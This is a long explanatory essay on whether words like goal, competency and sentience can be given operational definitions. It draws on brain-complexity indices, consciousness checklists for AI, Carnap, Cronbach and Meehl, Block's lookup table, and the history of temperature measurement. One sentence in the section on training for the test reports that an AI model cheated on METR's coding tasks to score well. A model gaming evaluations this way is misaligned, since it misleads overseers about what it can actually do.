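Patients with severe brain injuries may be unable to move or speak, so doctors want a test that requires no behaviour. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how a brain responds to a magnetic pulse. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the procedure.

1. *Disturb the brain.* A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons beneath it fire.
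2. *Record the response.* Electrodes on the scalp, 62 of them in that study, record electrical activity for 300 milliseconds.
3. *Turn it into ones and zeros.* Software estimates where in the brain the activity came from. Each place and moment gets a 1 if the pulse had a statistically significant effect there, and a 0 otherwise.
4. *Compress the result.* The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, counts how many new pieces it needs to build up the pattern.
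5. *Adjust the count.* This allows for the size of the pattern and the share of ones in it.

The algorithm reads a string from left to right. It copies as much as it can from the earlier part of the string and starts a new piece whenever copying fails.

| String | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, then the rest | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, then the rest | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 |

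A real recording is much longer. Suppose it has a million entries, a tenth of them ones. A random pattern of that kind would need about 23,500 pieces. If the patient's pattern needs 10,000, the index is 10,000 / 23,500, or about 0.43. If it needs 5,000, the index is about 0.21. A brain can score low because the pulse affects only the area under the coil, or because every area responds in the same way. It scores high when many areas affect one another and respond differently. Researchers usually stimulate several places and keep the highest score, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*.

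Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the usual cut-off of 0.31 in 2016 with 150 people, of whom 102 were healthy and 48 had brain injuries but could communicate. They tested people in states ranging from wakefulness to dreaming, deep sleep and anaesthesia, and judged whether each person had been conscious by what that person said at the time or on waking. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious with no mistakes. With 150 people, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, and a cut-off usually performs slightly better on the people used to set it.

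The dreamers didn't respond to anything around them, but they scored high on the index and later described experiences. So the index doesn't simply measure responsiveness, which was all the Pong team's definition of sentience required.

The researchers then tested patients who couldn't describe their experiences. Of 38 patients with small but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no such signs. In an earlier, smaller group, all the vegetative patients had scored between 0.19 and 0.31. The nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have misclassified them. *Beyond the brain* reports that unresponsive patients who score above about 0.31 tend to recover well. This offers some support for the first explanation, but a patient who later recovers may not have been conscious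 when tested.

The 0.31 cut-off applies to human brains measured with scalp electrodes. Researchers have adapted the method for animals by placing electrodes inside the brain, but there is no reason to expect the same cut-off to work there, and even less reason to expect it to work for a computer. Programs that scramble passwords change about half of their output, in no obvious pattern, when one character of the input changes. If we marked each changed bit with a 1, the result would hardly compress and the index would be close to 1, far above that of any waking person.

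### Checklists from theories of consciousness

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a different approach for AI systems in 2023. They listed what several scientific theories of consciousness require, in terms that someone could look for in a computer, and arrived at 14 indicator properties. An assessor uses a description of how a system works to judge which of these properties it has.

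Several of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that the mind has many specialised parts and that we become conscious of information when a central workspace makes it available to all of them. One indicator is therefore a form of attention that lets the system use its workspace to consult one part after another on a complex task. According to Keeling and colleagues, Butlin's team found "only a relatively weak case" that language models had any of the workspace indicators. A larger group published a shorter version of the team's report in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, keeping the same general method.

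The philosopher Henry Shevlin has pointed out a dilemma in applying these theories to machines. No machine will meet requirements that include the details of the human brain, but simple machines will meet very abstract ones. For example, another indicator, algorithmic recurrence, requires a system to feed the results of a calculation back into the same calculation. A thermostat can do this with one line of code that smooths its readings by adding 90% of its last estimate to 10% of the new measurement. A language model runs straight through its layers to produce each word, but then uses that word as input when producing the next. Whether this counts as recurrence depends on how we interpret the theory, and we can't settle that by testing the model further.

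The result also depends on how much we trust each theory. Suppose we give a 30% chance to a theory whose requirements a system seems to meet, and think that the system has an 80% chance of being conscious if that theory is right. We give another 30% to theories on which only living things can be conscious, and 40% to theories on which the system has a 5% chance. The overall probability is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

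If we move 20 points from the first theory to the theories that require life, the answer falls to 0.10, even though we have learned nothing new about the machine.

In January 2026, the research group Rethink Priorities published a model that makes this kind of calculation on a large scale, combining many indicators with several views of consciousness. In the model, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and counted much more strongly against it in simpler programs. Publishing the weights is useful because critics can change them and see how the result changes. But nobody can check the final probability the way forecasters check a 26% chance of rain, by counting how often it rained on a hundred days with that forecast.

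### The calibration problem

Most of these tests rely on people's reports of their own experience. Researchers know what a high PCI means because volunteers woke up and said whether they had been dreaming. They know that learning across a gap is associated with awareness because volunteers said what they had noticed. Theories of consciousness also come mainly from experiments in which people report what they saw.

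This works well when the subject is another human being. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes how Adrian Owen's group put questions to patients whom doctors had presumed vegetative. The group asked them to imagine playing tennis for yes and finding their way around their house for no. In healthy people, these two tasks produce very different patterns of brain activity. Some of the patients' scans showed the same patterns, which gave clear answers. The researchers could rely on this similarity because the patients had human brains and understood the question.

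We can't measure how accurate a test for feeling is in crabs, because we would need one group of crabs that we knew had feelings and another that we knew had none. Suppose that 95% of conscious people pass a test and only 5% of unconscious people do. If we started with a 50% chance that a patient was conscious, a pass would raise it to 95%. But if 95% of feeling crabs and half of unfeeling crabs would pass, a pass would raise the probability that a crab has feelings from 50% to only 66%. Nobody knows whether the pass rate for unfeeling crabs is closer to 5% or 50%, and we can't find out by testing more crabs.

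Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they measure pressures beyond the range of their old gauges. They check each new gauge against an old one where both work, then see whether new gauges of different designs agree at higher pressures. Researchers can similarly give a species tests of trade-offs, learning and brain activity. Passing all of them would be some evidence that the species has felt experience. But the tests might all be detecting complicated processing, which usually comes with feeling in people but might not in other species.

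A researcher who calibrates a test on animals whose feelings people already accept may also build people's prejudices into the result. *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans* finds the evidence for pain equally strong in fish and in crabs and their relatives, but more people accept that fish feel pain.

### Acting without an answer

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch asks whether a system is a *sentience candidate*, a question he considers easier to answer than whether it is sentient. A system qualifies if the evidence establishes a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to design precautions and assess them. If it falls short of this but the risks are serious, it is an *investigation priority*, which calls for more research. Keeling and colleagues, including Birch, put language models in this group.

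*The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog post about Birch's book, lists the eight markers of pain he uses for animals. Three concern anatomy: receptors for harmful stimuli, a brain region that combines information from different senses, and a connection between the two. Two concern painkillers: they change the animal's response to injury, and an injured animal learns to seek them out. The other three are weighing harm against reward, protecting a wound flexibly, and learning new ways to avoid harm. No single marker is essential, so an animal that can't learn much may still be treated as possibly feeling pain.

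This is a good reply to the calibration problem when precautions are cheap. Suppose that stunning a crab before boiling it costs 20p, and that we would pay £10 to spare an animal we knew to be in agony. Stunning is then worth it if the chance that crabs feel pain is above 2%, and we don't need a well-calibrated test to decide that. If the precaution cost £4, the chance would have to be above 40%, and the dispute over the evidence would matter a great deal. (Birch himself would leave such judgments to panels of citizens and not to a formula.)

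The approach is harder to apply to AI. Judging whether sentience is a "realistic possibility" still requires some idea of how often a system without feelings would show the markers, and a language model can produce most of the verbal ones because of its training text. We also don't know what precautions to take. A crab that feels pain would presumably prefer not to be boiled alive, but nobody knows whether deleting a conversation would be good or bad for a model, if it could be either.

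### Levin's view of sentience

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin suggests that consciousness accompanies certain processes that spend energy to reach goals. He infers that tissues and gene networks probably have a very small degree of consciousness too, since he finds such processes in them. He adds that the machinery people credit with producing consciousness in the brain also exists elsewhere in the body.

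On this view, if a person's organs and tissues have slight experiences of their own, a human being is made up of many consciousnesses, only one of which can usually talk. Levin mentions patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, leaving one half unable to speak. If he is right, the calibration problem is more serious. Casarotto's team classed a sleeper as unconscious if she woke and reported nothing, but she could report only what the talking part of her had experienced.

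Levin's best evidence that can be observed from outside is anaesthesia. Many general anaesthetics block the gap junctions between cells. The cells stay healthy, but the person's experience disappears until the drug wears off. Chemicals that block gap junctions also anaesthetise plants and the pond animal *Hydra*, and in planarians they disturb the shape of the regrowing head. Levin takes this as a sign that evolution uses the same networks to build bodies and minds.

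Anaesthetics disrupt both human experience and activity in a planarian's tissues. This is good evidence that both depend on communication between cells, but it doesn't show that the tissues lose an experience. We believe that anaesthetics remove experience in people because patients tell us they remember nothing, whereas a plant only stops moving. The same intervention can stop different processes, so its effect on a plant or a planarian doesn't show that either had an experience to lose.

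Levin also doubts, more generally, that anyone can say anything definitive from the outside about consciousness itself, as opposed to the behaviour and brain activity that go with it. He sees no rigorous way to show that a rival view is better than his. He suggests that one could learn more by physically joining one's brain to another system, but says this would create a new, composite subject. If a woman joined her brain to a planarian's and then reported a strange sensation, we couldn't tell whether the planarian had felt it beforehand.

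In 2026, Levin and Resnik set aside the hard problem of consciousness and addressed only the "easy" problems, such as memory and problem-solving. Their view that experience emerges somewhere along the spectrum of intelligence fits poorly with Levin's earlier remark that there may be no true zero. The later view is easier to defend because it doesn't require tissues to feel anything.

### What it might be like to be a thermostat

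The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, took the possibility of a conscious thermostat seriously in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He imagines going down a scale from people to mice, fish, slugs and simple networks, and asks where experience would disappear. Each step removes some complexity, but none seems an obvious place for experience to stop. At the bottom is a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action.

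Chalmers explored the idea that experience is present wherever there is information, so that any difference in a system's state that affects what it does would also be a difference in its experience. A person's visual experience has an enormous number of possible states because the processing behind it does. A thermostat would have only three experiences, one for each of its states, which could carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information at any moment. He compares these experiences to seeing only black, white or grey, but warns that even this suggests too much, because the thermostat wouldn't think about its experience or know that it was having one.

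The three experiences Chalmers describes correspond to the three beliefs McCarthy gave his thermostat. McCarthy's claim was about how to describe the device, so we can judge it by whether the description is useful. Usefulness can't settle Chalmers's claim, because it is about whether there is anything it is like to be the device.

Chalmers presents this as speculation. The argument from the scale has the same weakness as Levin's argument from continuity, but its strength is that anyone who finds the idea absurd has to say what a thermostat lacks. Ginsburg and Jablonka can answer that it lacks a rich kind of learning, and a workspace theorist can answer that it has no specialised parts to send information to. Both answers are reasonable, but each depends on a theory tested on people and other animals.

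We could measure the thermostat's PCI by warming its sensor and recording the response. The furnace would go off and stay off until the room had cooled, and because this pattern is so simple, the score would be close to zero. In a human patient, a score that low would be strong evidence of unconsciousness, because people with low scores have reported no experience after waking. We have no such reports from thermostats, so we can't draw the same conclusion from a thermostat's score.

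Even if thermostats have experiences, as Chalmers speculates, a cold room might not hurt them. Not every experience feels good or bad, and seeing a field of plain grey, for example, can feel neutral. The thermostat acts to end both "too cold" and "too hot", and we have no reason from its circuit to think that one is unpleasant and the other isn't. To find out whether anything feels bad to it, we would need a test for unpleasantness that didn't assume a nervous system like ours.

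## Objections to operational definitions

Researchers who test crabs for pain treat leaving a shell at a certain voltage as evidence of pain, not as what pain is. Definitions of *goal* and *competency* often make the test, or something close to it, the meaning of the word, and the Pong team did much the same with *sentience*. Philosophers and psychologists have objected to such definitions since Bridgman's time. Most of the objections have good replies, but a reply that works for *goal* often fails for *sentience*.

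### Two tests, two concepts

Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, so two procedures give two concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would fragment science. "Metals expand when they get hotter" would be one law for mercury thermometers and another for alcohol thermometers, and evidence for the first would not support the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel thought that concepts would multiply endlessly and that scientists would lose one of their main aims, a simple and unified account of what they observe. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, course notes on Hempel, adds that scientists often change their tests as their theories improve. On Bridgman's view, each improved test would define a new concept rather than measure the original one better.

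The reply is to treat agreement between tests as a discovery. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the example of electric current. We can measure a current by how much it heats a wire, how far it turns a magnetic needle, or how much silver it separates from a solution or hydrogen from water. If we introduce the word "current" with only one of these methods, we have adopted a convention, and no experiment can refute it. If we use two, we are also claiming that they agree. One ampere deposits about 4 grams of silver in an hour, or releases about 0.04 grams of hydrogen, and it is a fact about the world that a current depositing twice as much silver also releases twice as much hydrogen.

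A researcher who uses several tests for a goal is claiming that the tests agree. With five tests, there are ten pairs that could disagree. For a thermostat, disturbing the room, warming the sensor and turning the dial all indicate that it controls the temperature at the sensor. Agreement is less well tested in living tissue. The tadpole experiment tested whether displaced organs correct their positions, and the planarian experiment tested whether a changed target persists. Each experiment used only one of these tests, so neither shows that the two agree.

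We already know of a case where two measures of competency disagree. When Zhang and colleagues damaged the self-sorting lists in a different way, the ranking of bubble sort and selection sort reversed, so "tolerance of damage" covers at least two abilities.

Sentience poses a worse problem, because tests of responsiveness and brain complexity give opposite answers about dreamers, who barely respond to anything but score high on the index of brain complexity. The two tests therefore don't meet even Bridgman's minimum condition for using one word for what they measure, which is that their results agree.

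### The match that nobody put in water

Suppose we define "soluble in water" as "whenever somebody puts it in water, it dissolves". Carnap considers a wooden match that he burnt completely the day before. Nobody ever put it in water and now nobody can, so it never failed to dissolve in water. In standard logic, a rule that has had no occasion to fail counts as true, so by this definition the match was soluble, which is absurd.

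Under Tolman's definition, which Hempel quotes in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), a rat expects food at a place if, when it is hungry and finds its learned path blocked, it takes the side path that points straight there. A well-fed, sleeping rat doesn't meet the conditions, so on a strict reading it satisfies the definition for every place and expects food at all of them. Similarly, a thermostat that broke before it was installed would have the goals of both 20 °C and 5 °C.

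Carnap solved the problem with a weaker rule that applies only to things somebody puts in water. Such a thing is soluble if it dissolves and insoluble if it doesn't. The rule leaves the match, which was never put in water, in what he calls a "region of indeterminateness". We can shrink this region by adding laws. For example, if all things made of one substance are alike in solubility, and other pieces of wood haven't dissolved in water, then the match was insoluble.

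Inferring a thing's goals from tests on similar things usually works. An engineer can test ten thermostats from a production line and draw conclusions about the rest. The same reasoning supports Levin and Resnik's claim that an aborted embryo had a goal. But the inference depends on grouping things correctly. An experimenter who judged an octanol-treated planarian by its species and normal shape could easily have been wrong about what it would grow after the next cut. She also needed to consider its voltage pattern, and she could learn that only from the experiment.

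Competency depends on untested cases even more, because it includes how well a system copes with new circumstances. Once a worm has adapted to barium, barium is no longer new to it. A claim about competency is therefore always partly a prediction, and no list of past results can capture its full meaning.

Carnap's solution seems wrong for sentience. If nobody had ever tested a crab, his rule would not let us say whether crabs feel pain. We can leave the solubility of a rare substance undecided until somebody has a sample, but most people think that a crab in boiling water either feels something or doesn't, whatever experiments anyone has done. Bridgman might well have agreed. Behaviourists used his idea to keep private experience out of psychology, but he insisted that the checking and judging in science were "as private as my toothache", and he quarrelled with Stevens over this.

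### Measures that have to fit other findings

Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes what psychology students learn about operational definitions. A researcher who wants to study anger can't measure it directly, so she measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and defines anger as that measurement. By this definition, a man who raises his voice for a deaf relative is angry, and nobody can object that the measurement is mistaken, because it defines anger.

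Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no single measure is beyond question, researchers should state the laws that connect what they are studying to other things, at least some of them observable, and then check whether the measure behaves as those laws predict. Cronbach and Meehl call these laws a nomological network. A psychologist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food, for instance, won't define it as hours without food, because a rat that has been running all day needs more food than one that has slept.

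"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses as its main example a questionnaire score that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose the score also correlates 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is and 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair the person's thinking, but hardly at all with career plans or social class. Anxiety would explain all of these results better than ambition, which would not account for them.

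The thermostat's goal is part of a small but complete network, since the lamp, the broken wire and the turned dial all have the effects we would predict from a goal of 20 °C at the sensor.

The network for search efficiency (K) has almost no links to other measures. Chis-Ciure and Levin offer K as "an operationalization of intelligence", so we can ask what else a high K should correlate with. Perhaps a worm that scores 21 on barium should adapt to other poisons too, but the score gives no evidence of that. We could also check K with Cronbach and Meehl's method, which estimates how much of a score is irrelevant by squaring its correlation with something it isn't supposed to measure. If K had a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm of the size of the search space, 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in K would reflect the size of the space, leaving at most 19% for intelligence.

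Their remarks on aggressiveness fit the dispute over the neurons in the dish well. Suppose one psychologist uses the word to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Critics of the Pong experiment were like the first psychologist, because they had a different network in mind for *sentience*.

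A defender of operational definitions can accept nearly all of this. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thinks that psychologists who offered such definitions were only saying, partially and provisionally, which signs they would rely on. On her reading, a definition is a tool for starting an investigation, but someone must then carry out that investigation. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Psychologists have had decades to test their measures, far longer than anyone has had to test K, which dates from 2025.

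### Answers from a stored table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine passes any conversation test that is short enough, but the intelligence seems to belong entirely to the programmers.

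Nobody could build the lookup table. If a judge can make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. This supports treating conversation as evidence of intelligence, because anything that passes a long test in the real world almost certainly isn't using a table. It doesn't help someone who *defines* intelligence by conversation, because a definition is supposed to hold in merely possible cases too.

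The objection is weak when applied to goals. A thermostat could use a table with an entry, "on" or "off", for each tenth of a degree from 0 to 40 °C. It would regulate a room as well as any other thermostat, and it would have a goal in the engineering sense. To change that goal from 20 °C to 18 °C, however, an experimenter would have to change 20 of the 401 entries, whereas on an ordinary thermostat she would turn one dial. The objector can add a dial by storing a separate list for each of 401 settings, which makes 160,801 entries. A bigger table can always match the behaviour, but an experimenter who is allowed to inspect the mechanism can tell which device she has. Tests that interfere with a stored set point are therefore less vulnerable to the objection than purely behavioural tests.

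The definition of competency is more open to objection. K counts the moves a system makes but not the work of preparing it, so a robot with a stored route through a maze scores as well as one that works out the route. Choi's measure avoids this problem because a huge lookup table scores badly on it. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the maze solved, but it should if the walls are likely to move, because a table is no help with a maze that isn't in it.

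Most people would deny that Block's machine feels anything, even if it prints "that hurts" at all the right moments. The Pong team's definition might exclude the machine, since it requires adaptive *internal* processes and the machine's lookup table never changes. But each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the machine appears from outside to learn, and only someone who looked inside could apply the requirement. Checklists based on theories of consciousness avoid Block's objection because they require examining a system's internals, but they rely on those theories.

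### An old word with a new definition

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, worries that even when scientists agree on a technical definition, the public will misunderstand it. In a letter called *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he supposes that we define a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. This seems a natural test, and it isn't very hard to build a robot that passes. One passed about ten years before he wrote, and news reports announced that this conclusively proved robots were self-aware. Readers who didn't know the definition took the word in its usual sense. Ng sees the same temptation with artificial general intelligence, which a company could reach most easily by adopting a less demanding definition.

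Scientists do redefine ordinary words without causing trouble. In physics, a porter who stands still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it, but nobody concludes that the porter shouldn't be paid. Ng accepts that a careful, widely accepted definition can give researchers a clear milestone. The danger arises when people take a conclusion that depended on the old meaning and apply it to the new one.

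One way to catch this is to replace the word with its definition and see whether the conclusion still follows.

| Claim with the word | Claim with the definition | Does it still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat has the goal of 20 °C, so the furnace will run longer if we open a window | It acts to restore 20 °C, so the furnace will run longer | Yes |
| The worm solved barium intelligently, so it will probably cope with other poisons | It found a solution far faster than a random search would have, so it will probably cope with other poisons | Doubtful |
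| The neurons are sentient, so we should worry about their suffering | They respond adaptively to sensory impressions, so we should worry about their suffering | No |

The third row matters most because governments also use the word "sentient". Under Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, a committee reports on whether ministers have considered how their policies affect animals as sentient beings. If "sentient" meant responsive, sentience would not be a reason to limit the Act to animals.

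Levin and Resnik reply that categories "must evolve with the science", and they call the ordinary idea of intelligence something of an anachronism. They are right that a word's history shouldn't stop anyone from testing tissues for memory. But questions people asked using the old category may still need answers after it changes.

### Training for the test

A measurement often becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who pointed out in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. For example, if a hospital rewards surgeons for low death rates, some will turn away the sickest patients, and the rate will fall without any improvement in surgery.

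Cronbach and Meehl discuss a version of this in schools. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves her schoolwork, the test was measuring something real, but if it raises only the score, the test was a poor measure of her intellectual ability. Testers can therefore respond to the objection by checking for improvement outside the test. Suppose training on a set of puzzles raises a program's score on them from 40% to 80%, but its score on new puzzles of the same kind rises only from 40% to 45%. Only 5 of the 40 points gained came from an ability that carries over to new puzzles.

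Researchers could game a measure even when the system they study, such as a thermostat or a planarian, does not. A scientist who wants a high K can assume that the worm has to change more genes. Researchers can prevent this by specifying the random searcher before anyone knows the result. An AI model may itself find a way to score well without doing the task as intended, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's coding tasks. Developers can also raise a score with a better harness, as on ARC-AGI-3.

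The check for coaching fails with sentience. If training made a model pass a trade-off test, we would have no independent measure of feeling, comparable to schoolwork, that should improve too. A company can also train a chatbot to say that it suffers, or to deny it, and neither changes what we know about its feelings.

### How temperature became a quantity

Temperature is the best example for people who want to make a vague word measurable. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that mercury expands when things feel hotter, that observers agree more about the mercury's level than about how hot something feels, and that samples of one material always melt at nearly the same reading. Later, physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. The thermometer began as a substitute for touch, but everybody now trusts it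 over touch when the two conflict. For example, if you take one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, and put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, though its temperature is the same.

Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism, describes how the 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and made a scale by assuming that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature. His scale started at red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so at first it had no connection with any other scale. When people asked what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver to link the two scales, and got 21,877 °F for one of his furnaces, about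 twice as hot as the surface of the sun.

The chemist John Daniell could tell that Wedgwood's numbers were wrong without a thermometer reading in that range. Anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Wedgwood's figures put its melting point at about four and a half times the temperature of a full red heat, and neither the fuel nor the draught in an ordinary fire could account for such a rise. Chang argues that people had many ways to handle heat without measuring it, such as adding fuel, leaving a hot thing to cool, or putting two things in contact. These practices gave "temperature" a meaning in the kiln before anyone had a sound way to measure it there, and critics could check Wedgwood's scale against them.

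Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes how the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other in the 1840s. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at around 350 °C. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. He could find out that mercury-in-glass thermometers were unreliable without knowing the true temperature.

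How far do the three words share these advantages?

| What helped with temperature | Goal | Competency | Sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rough starting point that people shared | Machines with a set point that we can read | Success at tasks we understand | People's reports of what they feel |
| Ways to change it without measuring it | Turning a dial | Practice, injury | Injury and anaesthetics, at least in people |
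| Independent instruments that agree | In machines, yes; in tissues, mostly unchecked | Sometimes, within one problem space | Partly, in people |
| A theory of why they agree | Control theory | None that covers all spaces | None that most scientists accept |

Of the three terms, *goal* comes closest to having the kind of theoretical support that temperature has. Control theory explains why a system that opposes disturbances should stop opposing them when someone blocks its sensor, much as molecular theory explains why mercury and air both expand when heated. Researchers have good reasons for extending the word to tissues, but some of the first results may be badly wrong, as Josiah Wedgwood's temperature readings were when he measured kilns too hot for mercury thermometers.

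*Competency* may cover more than one quantity, as *heat* did before scientists distinguished it from temperature. Joseph Black's work in the 18th century showed that the two differ, since melting ice takes in a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. Speed, accuracy and the ability to handle new problems may likewise need to be separated. That would be progress, even if it left no single scale from amoebae to people.

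The comparison with temperature fails for sentience. Thermometers could correct our sense of heat because feeling hot was only a sign of something outside the person. With pain, the feeling is the thing we want to measure. A brain test might correct somebody's *report* of pain, for example if she woke during an operation and later forgot it. But if someone is in agony and the test shows no pain, the test is wrong. A theory can extend a measurement to cases where the original instruments can't be used. Cronbach and Meehl mention that physicists speak of the sun's temperature although nobody can put a thermometer in it. To measure feeling in crabs this way, we would need a theory of feeling as well supported as the theory of heat.

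### A family resemblance

Levin and Resnik think many of these objections don't apply to their account, because they don't offer strict definitions. They treat goal-directedness as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family-resemblance concept. He observed that the things we call games have no single feature in common. Chess, football and patience overlap in various ways, just as some members of a family share a nose and others a walk. One can list typical features of such a concept, but not conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

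This is a fair reply to the complaint about many tests for one word, since a family resemblance is supposed to have several signs. It also makes Block's machine less of a problem, because the machine might have some of the features and lack others. But Levin and Resnik don't follow it entirely, since their minimum of persistence and plasticity is an ordinary necessary condition, open to the usual counterexamples.

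A long list of criteria makes it harder to draw conclusions from the word "intelligent". One proposed definition lists 26 characteristics of intelligence, from persistence to morality, and says that a system's degree of intelligence corresponds roughly to which of them it has. Two systems could each have 14 of the 26 and share only the two required ones. If we heard that they were about equally intelligent, we would know very little about what either could do. In practice the traits probably cluster, since an animal that can plan can usually learn as well, but this is an empirical claim that Cronbach and Meehl's methods could test.

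Levin and Resnik's main defence is that the approach leads to discoveries. They call their claim pragmatist and hold that cognitive terms are "legitimately applicable" when using them brings progress. They argue that biologists can always explain a two-headed worm in terms of ion channels afterwards, but that people who knew about ion channels hadn't predicted it. Researchers found such effects by asking what tissues remember and what problems they solve.

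That is a strong argument against banning the vocabulary but a weaker one for using it, because we don't know what the same researchers would have found without it. One can hypothesise that a voltage pattern sets the number of heads after the next cut without mentioning memory. We would also have to count the ideas that failed. One could ask two groups of biologists with the same facts to propose experiments, one group thinking in terms of goals and memories and the other in terms of chemistry. If 8 of the first group's 20 experiments worked and 5 of the second group's 20, the difference could easily be luck. If each group proposed 200 and the totals were 80 and 50, the difference would be hard to dismiss. Levin and Resnik themselves say that people can recognise a fruitful framework only over decades, so the evidence is still incomplete.

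### Useful or true

Even a clear win in such a contest might show only that the words are convenient. A sailor can reliably find his position by treating the stars as points on a great sphere turning round the Earth, although no such sphere exists. False ideas can also lead to discoveries. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on how much work a heat engine can do, while thinking of heat as a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Physicists later rejected the fluid theory but kept the limit, and William Thomson used Carnot's work to define the absolute scale of temperature.

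But usefulness is sometimes good evidence of truth. If an idea keeps leading to surprising predictions that come out right, the simplest explanation is often that the idea is at least partly correct. So it helps to ask which part of an ascription the predictions depend on. The sailor can replace the turning sphere with a turning Earth and get the same position, and the physicists could remove Carnot's fluid and keep the predictions. If we can't remove a part without losing the predictions, their success supports that part.

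"The tissue remembers what to build" includes a claim that something in the worm persists after the octanol has gone and affects what grows after the next cut. The experiment supports this claim, because without it we would have no reason to expect normal-looking worms to produce two-headed ones in plain water. "Remembers" may also suggest that the tissue has some awareness of its past, but we can drop that suggestion without losing any predictions. Levin and Resnik want tissues and plant roots to count as "bona fide subjects" of behavioural science if research on them is fruitful. That standard seems right for the claim about persistence, but fruitful research of this kind doesn't support the claim about awareness.

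The same method shows that usefulness is a weak criterion for sentience. Saying that a crab is in pain helps us predict that it will protect a wound and give up a good shell to escape a shock. But we could make the same predictions by saying only that the crab is in a state that makes it do these things, without mentioning feeling. An observer could leave feeling out of her account of other people in the same way. She believes they feel pain largely because they resemble her, and she didn't learn about her own pain by finding it a useful hypothesis.
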